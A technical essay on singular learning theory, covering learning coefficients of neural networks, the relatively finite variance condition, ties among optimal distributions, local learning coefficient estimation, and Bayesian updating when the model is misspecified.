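Consider a network with one input, one output and H hidden units that apply tanh, when the true output is zero plus normal noise. This truth is realizable, since the network can set its weights to zero. The exact coefficient is

λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2), where r is √H rounded down

With 100 hidden units, the network has 200 parameters and λ = 5. With 10,000 units, it has 20,000 parameters and λ = 50.

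*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) again takes the true function to be zero and tests whether training the input weights makes predictions worse. If the learner fixes the input weights at random values and fits only the output weights, the model is regular. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, its excess loss is 500,000/n. Training both sets of weights doubles the number of trained parameters to two million, but Watanabe puts the excess loss at no more than 13,737/n.

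That figure comes from a formula for the limit of very wide layers, and with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units are far too few for it to apply. At these sizes, the inequality from which Watanabe derives the formula gives a bound of 170,000. The conclusion still holds, since training the input weights cuts the excess loss to about a third or less, but the advantage the theorem establishes is much smaller than the paper's example suggests.

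The rule in Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, also gives 170,000, and shows where the saving comes from. When the truth is zero, the bound on 2λ is the number of items a shopper can buy:

- The budget is the number of input weights, here one million.
- Each item is one output paired with one product of inputs, such as x1x2x3, and its price is the number of factors.
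- Only products whose degree occurs in the power series of the activation function are on sale, and the shopper can buy at most as many items as there are output weights.

For tanh, which has only odd powers, the shopper buys all 10,000 items at price 1 and spends the remaining 990,000 on 330,000 items at price 3, for a total of 340,000 items, so λ is at most 170,000. The swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), also has a squared term, so the shopper can spend the 990,000 on 495,000 items at price 2 instead. The total is then 505,000 items, and the bound rises to 252,500. Small input weights suppress the high powers in a network's output, so when a low power is missing, more parameters have almost no effect on the output.

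Kurumadani's bound can be higher than the exact coefficient. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, again with a true output of zero, the bound is d²/2, but the coefficient is 3d²/8 when d is even.

Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the free energy of deep networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, when the truth is a smaller ReLU network. If the inputs are bounded, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of parameters in the true network, however many surplus layers and units the learner has. A true network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, including biases, so the coefficient is at most 30.5.

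Not every geometric singularity lowers λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose activation function is a power. Let d be the number of parameters left after removing the directions in which rescaling the weights changes nothing. Where two smooth sheets of the set of network functions merely cross, λ can still be d/2. If the number of directions in which the parameters change the function to first order drops to r, λ is at most (d + r)/4. When the power is 3, Graziani's simplest network computes ba³x³ from two weights, a and b. Its coefficient is 1/2 when the true function is nonzero and 1/6 when the true function is zero.

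All these values and bounds assume that the truth is realizable, but one inequality in Watanabe's 2026 paper holds for any truth: the average free energy is no higher when the input weights are trained than when they are drawn from the prior and then fixed.

The values do not apply directly to trained networks, because engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the training loss, rather than by drawing parameters from a posterior. Levine lists as an open question whether the Bayesian account predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Researchers estimate coefficients near a trained network's parameters by random sampling, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the samplers used for large networks are not guaranteed to converge. Exact values for small models are useful for checking these samplers.

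### Truths close to a singularity

A superfluous component rarely has exactly zero effect in practice. *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (Watanabe and Amari, 2002) examines what happens when the effect is small. The model takes y to be a(b1e1(x) + … + bNeN(x)) plus normal noise with variance 1, where the ej are fixed, uncorrelated functions with mean square 1. The parameters a and b1, …, bN affect the output only through the N products abj. A regular model with those products as its coefficients would have an excess loss of N/(2n).

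If the true coefficients are all zero, the truth is singular and the excess is only 1/(2n) for every N of at least 2. Watanabe and Amari moved the truth away from zero by setting the length of the vector of true coefficients to s/√n. Its KL divergence from the singular case is then s²/(2n). As n grows, the truth moves closer to the singularity, so it stays about equally hard to distinguish from zero. They varied s and N and computed the Bayesian excess loss numerically for N from 2 to 6:

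| N | When the excess loss is above N/(2n) |
|---|---|
| 2 | s above 2.8 |
| 3 | s between 3.8 and 6.8 |
| 4 or more | never |

*Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (Watanabe and Amari, 2003) states the same division between at most three input parameters and more than three.

The prior explains the pattern. Writing the coefficients as products gives the coefficient vector a prior density that, near zero, is proportional to its length raised to the power −(N − 1). This pulls the predictions towards zero, which helps when the true coefficients are small and can hurt when they are moderately large. For large s, the excess loss is approximately

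[N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s²]/(2n)

so at a distance the pull is slightly harmful for N = 2 and helpful for N ≥ 4.

These results also describe a fixed true distribution as the sample grows. When N = 2 and the true distribution is 0.01 nats from the singular case, the product form predicts better than the regular model up to about 390 observations and slightly worse after that. By 10,000 observations, its excess loss is about 0.25% higher than the regular model's.

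### How sample size decides

Regions of a large parameter set can differ in both fit and complexity. In one region, a network may use few hidden units and approximate the truth, while in another it uses more units and reproduces the truth exactly. Each region has its own best loss Lk and coefficient λk, and its free energy is roughly nLk + λk log n. A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−free energy), so the region with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calls this internal model selection.

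Suppose a simple region has an approximation error of 0.001 nats and λ = 5, while an exact region has no approximation error and λ = 20. Leaving out the entropy, which is the same for both, and all bounded terms, the free energies are:

| Observations | Simple region: 0.001n + 5 log n | Exact region: 20 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.5 | 138.2 |
| 10,000 | 56.1 | 184.2 |
| 100,000 | 157.6 | 230.3 |
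| 1,000,000 | 1,069.1 | 276.3 |

The two are equal at about 180,000 observations. With fewer, the posterior concentrates on wrong parameters, even though the model contains the truth. On average, the switch from odds of 100 to 1 for the simple region to 100 to 1 against it takes about 10,000 observations. Chance variation in the data can easily move the switch by 20,000 observations in either direction.

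The switch also comes later than is best for prediction. The excess loss is about 0.001 + 5/n in the simple region and 20/n in the exact one, so the two are equal at 15,000 observations. At 100,000, a learner confined to the exact region would lose 0.0002 nats per prediction, but the full posterior is still concentrated in the simple region and loses about 0.00105. This is because free energy adds up the losses from predicting each observation in turn, so it still includes the exact region's large early losses. Watanabe and Amari noticed a similar conflict near singularities. When the truth is at a divergence of c/n from zero, a learner who minimizes free energy will choose the model y = 0 in large samples, however large c is.

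According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, when the posterior jumps from one region to another as data accumulate, it is hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

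## When the truth lies outside and the best fit is singular

The excess loss of Bayesian prediction shrinks like λ/n if the truth is realizable, and also if the best fit is unique and sharp. When the truth is nonrealizable and the best fit is singular, the excess loss may shrink much more slowly, or the learner may keep switching indefinitely between two wrong distributions. The shape of the expected loss alone does not determine which of these will happen, because the outcome also depends on how much the loss on a sample varies around its expected value.

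### Why chance is harmless when the model is right

As before, p0 is the best distribution in the model, and f(x, w) = log(p0(x)/p(x|w)) is the extra log loss at x from using p(x|w) instead of p0(x). Its mean under the true distribution q is E[f] = K(w). Over n observations, the total extra loss has mean nK(w) and, near the optimum, a standard deviation of about √(nE[f²]). We can reliably tell from the data that p(x|w) fits worse than p0 only if the mean is well above the standard deviation.

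Realizability guarantees this through an identity. Since e^(−f) is p(x|w)/p0(x), its average under p0 is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1, so E[e^(−f)] = 1 when q = p0. For small f, e^(−f) is about 1 − f + f²/2, so E[f] is about half of E[f²]. A parameter with nK = 50 therefore has a total extra loss of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of only 10. Random variation can mask the extra loss only when K is of order 1/n.

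If q differs from p0, the average of e^(−f) need not be 1, and the same expansion gives

E[f] ≈ ½E[f²] − (E[e^(−f)] − 1)

When the average of e^(−f) is above 1, the two terms on the right can nearly cancel. The expected loss then hardly rises as w moves away from the optimum, even though the loss on individual observations changes a lot.

### Relatively finite variance

Watanabe's theory excludes this possibility with a condition called relatively finite variance. It requires a constant c > 0 such that, for every w near the optimum,

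E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

In his 2010 paper on learning curves, Watanabe used a similar condition, which requires K(w) to be at least a constant times the KL divergence from p0 to p(x|w). He called it renormalizability, borrowing the term from physics, where it describes systems that follow a universal law after a suitable rescaling. The two conditions are equivalent if, for example, there are finitely many outcomes and q and p0 both give each one positive probability.

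Every realizable truth satisfies the condition under mild assumptions. Since E[e^(−f)] = 1, we can write K as E[f + e^(−f) − 1]. For any M > 0 and t ≤ M, t + e^(−t) − 1 is at least t²/(2 + M), so if f never exceeds M, the condition holds with c = 1/(2 + M). With normal noise f has no upper limit, but Graziani finds by direct calculation that E[f²] = K(2 + K) for networks with a realizable truth. The condition then holds with c = 1/(2 + K_max), where K_max is the largest K in the parameter set.

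Every regular truth also satisfies this condition. For a small step u away from w0, K is about ½uᵀJu and E[f²] is about uᵀIu. Because J is positive definite, the ratio K/E[f²] is at least half the smallest eigenvalue of J divided by the largest eigenvalue of I. In the normal-mean model with true variance 4, where J = 1 and I = 4, the ratio is 1/8 near the optimum, compared with ½ when the true variance is 1. Farther away, K stays above some positive level and E[f²] is bounded, so the condition holds on the rest of a closed and bounded parameter set if c is small enough.

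Watanabe's formulas also apply to some truths that are both nonrealizable and singular. The argument for realizable truths requires only that E[e^(−f)] be at most 1. This always holds if the model contains every weighted average of its members. It also holds for the two-group mixture when the truth is N(0, ½), by the earlier calculation. For this mixture, K is at least about as large as E[f²] near the two lines of optimal parameters, so the formulas apply with λ = ½.

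Reduced-rank regression is another example. In the 2012 paper's simulation, the true matrix had rank 3, so models of rank 1 and 2 could not represent it. Their best fits are singular only because different pairs of factors give the same product. The theoretical value of λ is 5.5 for rank 1 and 10 for rank 2, below the d/2 values of 6 and 12. Watanabe's estimates averaged 5.50 and 9.93 over 100 data sets.

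WBIC can work when the truth is both unrealizable and singular, as claimed in that paper's abstract, but the theorem covers only cases that satisfy the condition.

### A truth at the centre of a curve

Watanabe's 2010 counterexample is the earlier model of two-dimensional normal distributions with means on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)) and the true mean at (0, 0). The best parameter is a = 0, and K(a) = a⁴/2. For an observation (x, y),

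f = a⁴/2 − ax − h(a)y, where h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1 ≈ −a²/2

The mean of f is a⁴/2 but its mean square is about a², so the ratio of the mean to the mean square tends to zero as a does. Therefore no constant c can satisfy the condition.

An equal mixture of normal distributions with means μ and −μ has an expected loss of the same shape. When the true μ is 0, K is about μ⁴/4. But E[f²] is about μ⁴/2, so the condition holds, and the Bayesian excess loss is about 1/(4n). In the curve model, changing the parameter a shifts the distribution sideways. This changes the loss on single observations by an amount proportional to a, but the increases and decreases almost cancel on average.

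To find the consequences, add up f over the sample. Let ξ be the sum of the x coordinates divided by √n, which follows a standard normal distribution. The total extra loss is about

na⁴/2 − √n ξa

The term in y is smaller by a factor of order n^(−1/6). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2na³ = √n ξ, so the maximum likelihood estimate is

â ≈ (ξ/2)^(1/3) n^(−1/6)

Halving the typical error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times in a regular problem. The excess loss of the fitted distribution is â⁴/2, which averages about 0.165 n^(−2/3). (Watanabe's printed constants are about 2.5 times as large, apparently because the calculation omits a factor of 2^(−4/3).) With a million observations, the average excess is about 0.0000165 nats, about 33 times the 1/(2n) of a realizable, regular problem with one parameter.

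The excess is still tiny, but the error bars are far too narrow. The total loss has second derivative 6nâ² at its minimum, so the posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√(6nâ²), which shrinks like n^(−1/3). The error in â shrinks only like n^(−1/6). If ξ = 1 and n is a million, â is 0.079 and the posterior's standard deviation is 0.005, so the best parameter is 15 standard deviations from â. At that sample size, a 95% credible interval contains the best parameter in fewer than one sample in ten. When a regular model is wrong, the coverage converges to an incorrect level, such as 67%, but here it falls towards zero.

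Prediction is less affected. The centre of the predictive distribution is an average of points along an arc, so it lies slightly inside the arc and closer to the true mean. This gain outweighs the error in â, so the Bayesian loss averages 0.165 n^(−2/3) below L0. The loss from a single posterior draw is above L0 by the same amount on average.

Watanabe's equation of state also holds here. The Bayesian training loss averages 0.824 n^(−2/3) below L0, and adding the WAIC correction V/n, which averages 0.659 n^(−2/3), gives the correct generalization loss. The equation requires that the loss on any single observation vary little across the posterior, and that one more observation change the posterior little. It does not depend on λ or on the rate 1/n. However, V now grows like n^(1/3) instead of approaching a constant, and at a million observations it averages about 66 in a model with one parameter.

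The free energy also departs from the usual expansion. Since K is proportional to a⁴, λ is ¼, and the expansion gives an average of nL0 + ¼ log n. The actual average is lower than nL0 by about 0.49 n^(1/3) minus a logarithmic term. WBIC captures the n^(1/3) term but overstates the logarithmic term by (log n)/6, or 2.3 nats at a million observations.

This behaviour occurs only because the true mean is exactly at the centre of the circle that the curve follows near a = 0. If we move the true mean to (0, t) for a small t, K gains a term of about ta²/2. For t = 0.1, the truth is regular with J = 0.1, and the excess loss of maximum likelihood for large n is 5/n, ten times the usual value for one parameter. For t = −0.1, the true mean is beyond the centre, and two equally good parameters, about 0.22 and −0.22, replace a = 0 as the best.

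### Equally good wrong answers

Ties violate the condition of relatively finite variance even more severely. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) give a short proof in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. If two different distributions tie for best, the mean of their log ratio is zero. Relatively finite variance would then force the mean square to be zero too, making the two distributions identical.

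The simplest example has truth N(0, 1) and only two hypotheses, N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), each 0.5 nats from the truth. An observation x changes the log odds in favour of N(1, 1) by

−½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = 2x

With equal prior probabilities, the log odds after n observations are twice the sum of the data. They follow a random walk with no drift, and their standard deviation is 2√n. The learner gives one of the two false hypotheses more than 99% probability in 82% of samples after 100 observations and in 98% after 10,000.

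The learner's confidence does not last, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. The hypothesis that leads after 10,000 observations has a one-in-four chance of trailing after 20,000. As the sample grows, the swings take longer, and the learner spends a growing share of the time nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

A near tie can also cause errors at realistic sample sizes. If the true mean is 0.01, then N(1, 1) is better by 0.02 nats per observation. After 10,000 observations, the log odds in its favour have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 200, so they favour the worse hypothesis in 16% of samples. In a realizable problem with normal distributions, the same gap of 0.02 nats gives a mean of 200 but a standard deviation of only 20, and mistakes are practically impossible. The sample size needed to separate two hypotheses grows as 1/gap in the realizable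 problem and as 1/gap² near a tie.

Nagayasu and Watanabe work out the free energy when a finite number of distributions tie. They divide the parameter set into regions, each containing one best distribution and satisfying relatively finite variance. The free energy of the whole model is then roughly that of the region that fits the sample best. Each region's training loss varies by chance, and picking the lowest total lowers the average by an amount proportional to √n:

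average F = nL0 − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the regions' coefficients and multiplicities, weighted by how often each region fits best. The constant μ is the expected maximum of the chance variations. With two tied distributions, μ is √(s²/(2π)), where s² is the variance of their log ratio for one observation. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), s² = 4 and μ is about 0.80. If the generalization loss has a regular expansion, its average is L0 − μ/(2√n) plus smaller terms.

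| | Condition holds | Truth at the centre of the curve | Tie between N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term of average free energy, minus nL0 | λ log n | −0.49 n^(1/3) | −0.80 √n |
| Bayesian loss, minus L0 | λ/n | −0.165/n^(2/3) | −0.40/√n |

Nagayasu and Watanabe expect the powers in the last column to be the most extreme possible. This is plausible, since a sum of n independent terms with finite variance typically differs from its mean by order √n.

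One example is a regression in which x is uniform between −2 and 2. The true curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, stays at 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, and then falls back to 0. The model is a single S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))), which can follow the rise or the fall but not both. The best parameters (a, b) are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), whose curves are mirror images.

They simulated this with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and sample sizes from 100 to 600, averaging over at least 10,000 data sets at each size. The average free energy followed the formula, apart from a roughly constant offset that the theory allows. Their formula gives μ of about 1.8 here, so at 600 observations the new term lowers the free energy by about 43 nats, while the usual term, log n, raises it by 6.4. An expansion without the √n term would have failed visibly. (The prior printed for a runs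 from 0 to 20, which would exclude one of the two optima, so it is probably a misprint.)

Their explanation for the lower generalization loss is less convincing. They suggest that the posterior can select whichever of the best distributions is closer to the data. That explains the lower free energy, which measures fit to the sample, but both distributions have the same expected loss, L0, on fresh data, so a learner who always chose one of them would gain nothing. Prediction improves because the odds between the two are nearly even in some samples, and the learner then averages them. An equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) is only 0.13 nats from the truth, compared with 0.5 for either alone.

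Nagayasu and Watanabe leave open whether WAIC works under ties. In the two-hypothesis example, it works on average. The training loss is about 1.20/√n below L0 and the correction adds 0.80/√n on average, so WAIC averages 0.40/√n below L0, which is correct. But in most large samples the posterior is nearly certain, V is practically zero, and WAIC leaves the training loss uncorrected. The average is correct only because V is enormous in the rare samples with nearly even odds, so it doesn't make WAIC reliable for a single data set.

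### What this means for neural networks

Exchanging hidden units in a network changes the parameters but not the distribution, so it does not create a tie of this kind, but symmetry in the data can. Suppose y equals x plus noise, where x and the noise are both standard normal in two dimensions, and a linear network passes x through a single hidden unit. The network fits best when it projects x onto a line through the origin, and every direction is equally good. Which direction best fits a given sample is then a matter of chance, and by the same reasoning as for finite ties, this reduces the free energy by about 1.09√n. If one coordinate of x varied more than the other, the tie would disappear.

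For large networks, researchers are mostly interested in the local learning coefficient, the exponent λ obtained by counting only the volume near one parameter w*, usually the result of training. They estimate it by sampling parameters near w* from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β. They then subtract the training loss at w* from the average training loss of the samples and multiply the difference by nβ.

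The theorem behind this estimator has a long list of conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, set them out:

- Every distribution in the model gives positive probability to the same outcomes as the truth.
- The prior is confined to a closed and bounded set whose edges are given by analytic functions (functions that equal their power series locally), and it is itself the product of an analytic and a smooth function.
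- All the best parameters give the same distribution.
- The log ratio f has a finite mean square and is analytic in the parameters.
- The mean of f is at least a constant times its mean square.

They use "relatively finite variance" to mean the last condition together with the one that rules out ties. Other recent papers make similar assumptions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) assumes a closed and bounded parameter set, an analytic loss and relatively finite variance, and its main theorem also requires a realizable truth. Kurumadani assumes realizability from the start. Levine describes the requirements as analyticity and "a mild variance bound". Takio and Suzuki call a model "singular" only if it is not regular but satisfies the variance condition.

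Some of these conditions clearly fail in practice. ReLU units have a corner at zero, so networks that use them are not analytic. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the normal prior they use to keep samples near w* does not have bounded support. Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws a severe theoretical weakness for language. They partly avoid the problem by treating each full context window, rather than each token, as one observation.

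Relatively finite variance is harder to judge. The condition is mild in that it holds whenever the truth is realizable or regular, but a language model's learning problem is probably neither. Watanabe's counterexample depends on a coincidence, which suggests that exact violations are rare, though near violations could still matter at the sample sizes people use. Graziani verifies the condition only for a realizable truth, and no one seems to have published a test on a trained network.

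Existing checks of the estimator do not fill this gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the exact coefficients are known, and the best recovered them fairly well. But the data came from a linear map that the networks can represent exactly, so the condition held automatically. Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran two samplers on a small transformer trained on text, for which no exact value is available.

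Urdshals and colleagues used a more indirect approach on Pythia, a family of language models. They rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found how many values each model needed to keep the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The estimates therefore track a measurable property of the network. But both quantities rise during training, which makes a correlation easier to obtain, and the fits leave out the checkpoints outside the linear range. The estimates are also only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which the paper lists as a problem.

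Sampling only near one optimum removes the problem of distant ties, such as the one between the rising and falling curves in the regression example. But the failure in Watanabe's curve model occurs around a single point, so the local estimate is still wrong. The true coefficient is ¼. With β = 1/log n and w* set to the fitted parameter, the estimate approaches ½, the value for a regular parameter, as n grows. With w* set to the best parameter, 0, the estimate averages about −3 at a million observations and keeps falling.

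*Modes of Sequence Models* suggests that the distribution that matters for these estimates may be simpler than the actual distribution of text. The paper breaks a distribution over sequences into patterns of different strengths and removes the weak ones to get a coarser distribution. It proves that replacing the true distribution with the coarse one barely changes the estimate, provided that the weak patterns have little effect on the network's loss and gradients. If a network could reproduce the coarse distribution exactly, the problem would be realizable with respect to it and the variance condition would hold, but the theorem does not show that this is possible.

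The theorem also requires the pull towards w* to be stronger than nβ times the largest curvature of the training loss. Urdshals and colleagues used a pull of 300 and nβ = 30 for Pythia, so the curvature would have to stay below 10 in every direction.

A direct test of the variance condition looks feasible for text. A researcher could take parameters at decreasing distances from a well-trained w*, compute f on held-out data, and see whether the mean of f divided by its mean square approaches zero. The main difficulty is the amount of data needed, because the mean can be tiny. In Watanabe's curve model at a = 0.1, the mean of f is 0.00005 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so even four million observations would only reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. The test would also need w* to be close to a true minimum of the expected loss, which training does not guarantee.

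## Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false

People usually read the Bayesian probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true. If the true distribution lies outside the model, every hypothesis in the model is false, and anyone who knows this should give each one probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no data could then raise these probabilities above zero. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, argues that scientists often know that all their hypotheses are false. Meteorologists relate a tropical storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum pressure with a formula that rests on physically impossible idealizations. Linguists compare family trees in which a language splits instantly into two that never influence each other again. These scientists still assign positive probabilities to their hypotheses and update them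 in the usual way.

### Where belief settles

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a particular set of parameters as the data accumulate. The set consists of the parameters allowed by the prior whose distributions are closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, a result that Jewson credits to Berk and later authors.

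A comparison of two hypotheses, p1 and p2, shows why. After n observations, the log odds in favour of p1 are

log(prior odds) + Σi log(p1(Xi)/p2(Xi))

The average log likelihood ratio, log p1(x)/p2(x), approaches KL(q‖p2) − KL(q‖p1), so the sum of these ratios grows in proportion to n in favour of the hypothesis closer to q. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner considers only 50% and 80%. The divergences are 0.020 and 0.105 nats, so each toss adds about 0.085 nats, on average, to the log odds for 50%. After 1,000 tosses the learner is practically certain that the probability of heads is 50%, which is false.

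Berk's set can contain several parameters, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges, as with the two tied normal hypotheses in the previous section.

Infinite models raise a further difficulty because the law of large numbers applies to each hypothesis separately. At any sample size, a few hypotheses may fit the data far better than they fit the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still concentrates near the distributions in the model closest to the true one, at a rate that depends on two conditions. An entropy condition limits how many clearly different distributions the model contains, and a prior-mass condition requires enough prior probability near the closest ones. Such theorems need stronger assumptions than similar theorems for correct models.

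### What the probabilities could mean

Berk's theorem suggests reading the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is the best approximation in the model. Vassend objects that Bayes' rule needs a prior and a likelihood for the same proposition. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 30% of the time gives a probability to every sequence of tosses, but the proposition that 30% is the best available value does not, because it leaves open how the coin really behaves. A learner who puts the prior on the second proposition and takes the likelihood from the first does not meet Vassend's requirement.

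Vassend attaches the probability to the hypothesis itself and changes the axioms, so that the probability is how likely the hypothesis is to be closest to the truth. Vassend credits Jan Sprenger with a counterfactual alternative, in which it is the probability the hypothesis would have if one of the hypotheses were true. Vassend argues that each reading can be translated into the other. Niiniluoto (2021) replies that this is basically correct but that the technical details need repair.

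Neither reading makes the posterior probabilities reliable. When the true variance is 4, the normal-mean model's 95% credible intervals are too narrow, so someone who reads the 95% as confidence in the best approximation is overconfident. On the counterfactual reading the 95% is correct, but only for a world where the variance is 1, and the learner has to make decisions in one where it is 4.

Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker (2016) avoid truth altogether. In their account, which Jewson adopts, the posterior is the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions ρ over the parameters, it minimizes

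(average over ρ of −log p(data|w)) + KL(ρ‖prior)

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. Substituting Bayes' rule shows that their sum equals KL(ρ‖posterior) + F, where F is the free energy. Since F does not depend on ρ, the minimum is at ρ = posterior. The derivation does not assume that any parameter is true. The KL penalty also ensures that updating on the data in two batches gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

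This justifies the posterior only to someone who accepts the objective, as Jewson acknowledges. The argument is weakest on the relative weight of the two terms. Doubling the first term narrows the posterior without changing the best-fitting parameter. A weight of 1 gives credible intervals the right width in large samples if the model is correct, but the argument doesn't justify preferring 1 to ½ when the model is wrong.

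Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi hold that the most important step, checking the model, must happen outside Bayesian updating. Posterior probabilities sum to one, so updating can move belief from one listed hypothesis to another but can't reveal that all of them are poor. In the coin example, the learner becomes certain of a fair coin while watching about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. That count is more than six standard deviations above the number expected from a fair coin, so comparing the two refutes the hypothesis, and the analyst should then revise the model.

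In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* and its supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) agree with this advice for people who want to understand a phenomenon, but consider it incomplete. Many people plan to keep using a model they know is wrong, such as a spam filter that treats words in an oversimplified way, because it contains a good enough predictor. They learn nothing new from a failed check. They need Bayesian updating to find the good predictor, and sometimes it fails to do so.

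### A guarantee that holds for any data

Suppose the learner has a list of hypotheses p1, p2, … with prior weights π1, π2, …. The Bayesian mixture gives the whole sample the probability

P(X1, …, Xn) = Σj πj pj(X1, …, Xn) ≥ πi pi(X1, …, Xn)

for every i, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log P(X1, …, Xn) ≤ −log pi(X1, …, Xn) + log(1/πi)

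The left side is the free energy, which is also the learner's cumulative log loss when predicting each observation from the earlier ones. So the learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log(1/πi). With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, the total excess over the best of them is at most 6.9 nats, however many observations there are. The bound holds even if the observations depend on one another, or if someone who knows the learner's method chose them to increase its loss.

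A single value of a continuous parameter has prior weight zero, so the bound needs something in place of that weight, such as the log n terms in the free energy. Grünwald and van Ommen use Andrew Barron's version of the bound for independent draws. Averaged over the first n predictions, the expected excess loss over the best distribution in their regression model is at most of order (log n)/n, even though the model is wrong.

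The bound limits how much worse than the best hypothesis the mixture can predict, but not how much better. If an average of bad distributions predicts better than the best single one, the posterior can stay on the bad ones without violating the bound. The equal mixture of the two tied normal hypotheses was such an average, but with only two hypotheses, the advantage disappears when the posterior concentrates on one of them. The advantage can last much longer in a model with many other bad distributions to average.

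This cannot happen in a convex model, one that contains every weighted average of its members, because the average is then itself a member and cannot be closer to the truth than the best member. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some average of members is closer to the truth than the best member, and "benign" otherwise. Linear regression is not convex in this sense. Averaging two sets of coefficients gives another set, but averaging the corresponding distributions can give one outside the model. For example, two normal curves with well-separated centres average to a curve with two peaks, which is not in the model.

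### A list with endless lucky guessers

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) describes a problem in which Bayesian learning remains suboptimal however much data it receives. The learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, and has an infinite list of rules, each of which predicts that the label equals its own feature. Rule 0 is wrong on a random 20% of examples. In one version, every other rule is right on the easy 40% of examples and guesses at random, independently of the rest, on the hard 60%, so each is wrong 30% of the time.

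Bayes' rule applies to distributions, so the learner turns each rule into a family of distributions with one parameter θ, the probability that the label differs from the rule's prediction. This probability is the same whatever the features are. The resulting model is wrong because the other features reveal the label on easy examples, but the distributions for rule 0 do not depend on them.

After m examples, about 0.6m of them hard, any given bad rule has a chance of about 2^(−0.6m) of having classified every hard example correctly. One of the first 2^(0.6m) or so rules therefore probably has a perfect record. The prior on rule k falls roughly like 1/k, which puts this lucky rule about 0.6m bits behind rule 0 at the start. But rule 0, with its 20% errors, has a log loss of about 0.72m bits, and the lucky rule has almost none. To leading order, the lucky rule leads by 0.12 bits per example,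 or about 120 bits after 1,000 examples.

The lucky rule soon starts making mistakes, but by then the learner has moved on to luckier rules further down the list. The most probable rule therefore keeps being wrong 30% of the time, even if rule 0 started with a prior probability close to one. Grünwald and Langford can raise this error rate to nearly 36% by changing the share of hard examples. They also prove that the full Bayesian mixture's error rate can stay at nearly 26%, using a variant in which the bad rules sometimes all err together.

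The mixture bound limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong label, it assigns the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least one bit. Because its total loss can exceed rule 0's only slightly, its number of mistakes cannot be much larger than rule 0's loss in bits. If the best rule errs 5% of the time, its loss is 0.29 bits per example, and over a long run the mixture errs on at most about 29% of examples.

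Because the bad rules err on different examples, averaging them can give lower log loss than rule 0 even though it gives more mistakes. This happens with an even average over very many bad rules, each with θ near zero. On easy examples the rules all agree, so the average is nearly certain and right. On hard examples they split evenly, so the average gives each label probability one half and has a log loss of one bit. Overall, its log loss is 0.60 bits per example, compared with 0.72 for rule 0. But a learner who picks labels from the average is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% for rule 0.

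Making the model convex would remove the discrepancy between the average and the model's members, but Grünwald and Langford show that it can make the predicted labels less accurate. In another example, each of three rules is wrong one third of the time. In each round, one rule chosen at random is right and the other two make the same coin-flip guess. The best single distribution loses 0.92 bits per example and the best average loses only 0.79, so a learner with the convex model should converge to the average. But the average predicts the majority label, which is right only when the coin-flip guess is right, so it is wrong half the time, compared with one third for each rule alone.

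Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet their infinite list of rules in practice. Ordinary regression is harder to dismiss.

### Regression with uneven noise

Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four of 50 normally distributed inputs, plus noise. The learner averaged over regressions on the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50, all with constant noise variance. In the control experiment, the noise variance was in fact constant, at 1/40. In the other experiment, each observation had probability 1/2 of having all its inputs and its outcome exactly zero, and otherwise its noise had variance 1/20.

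The average noise variance is 1/40 in both experiments, so both have the same closest distribution, which has four inputs, the true coefficients and variance 1/40. There are no outliers. The points at zero lie exactly on the true function, so one might expect them to be harmless.

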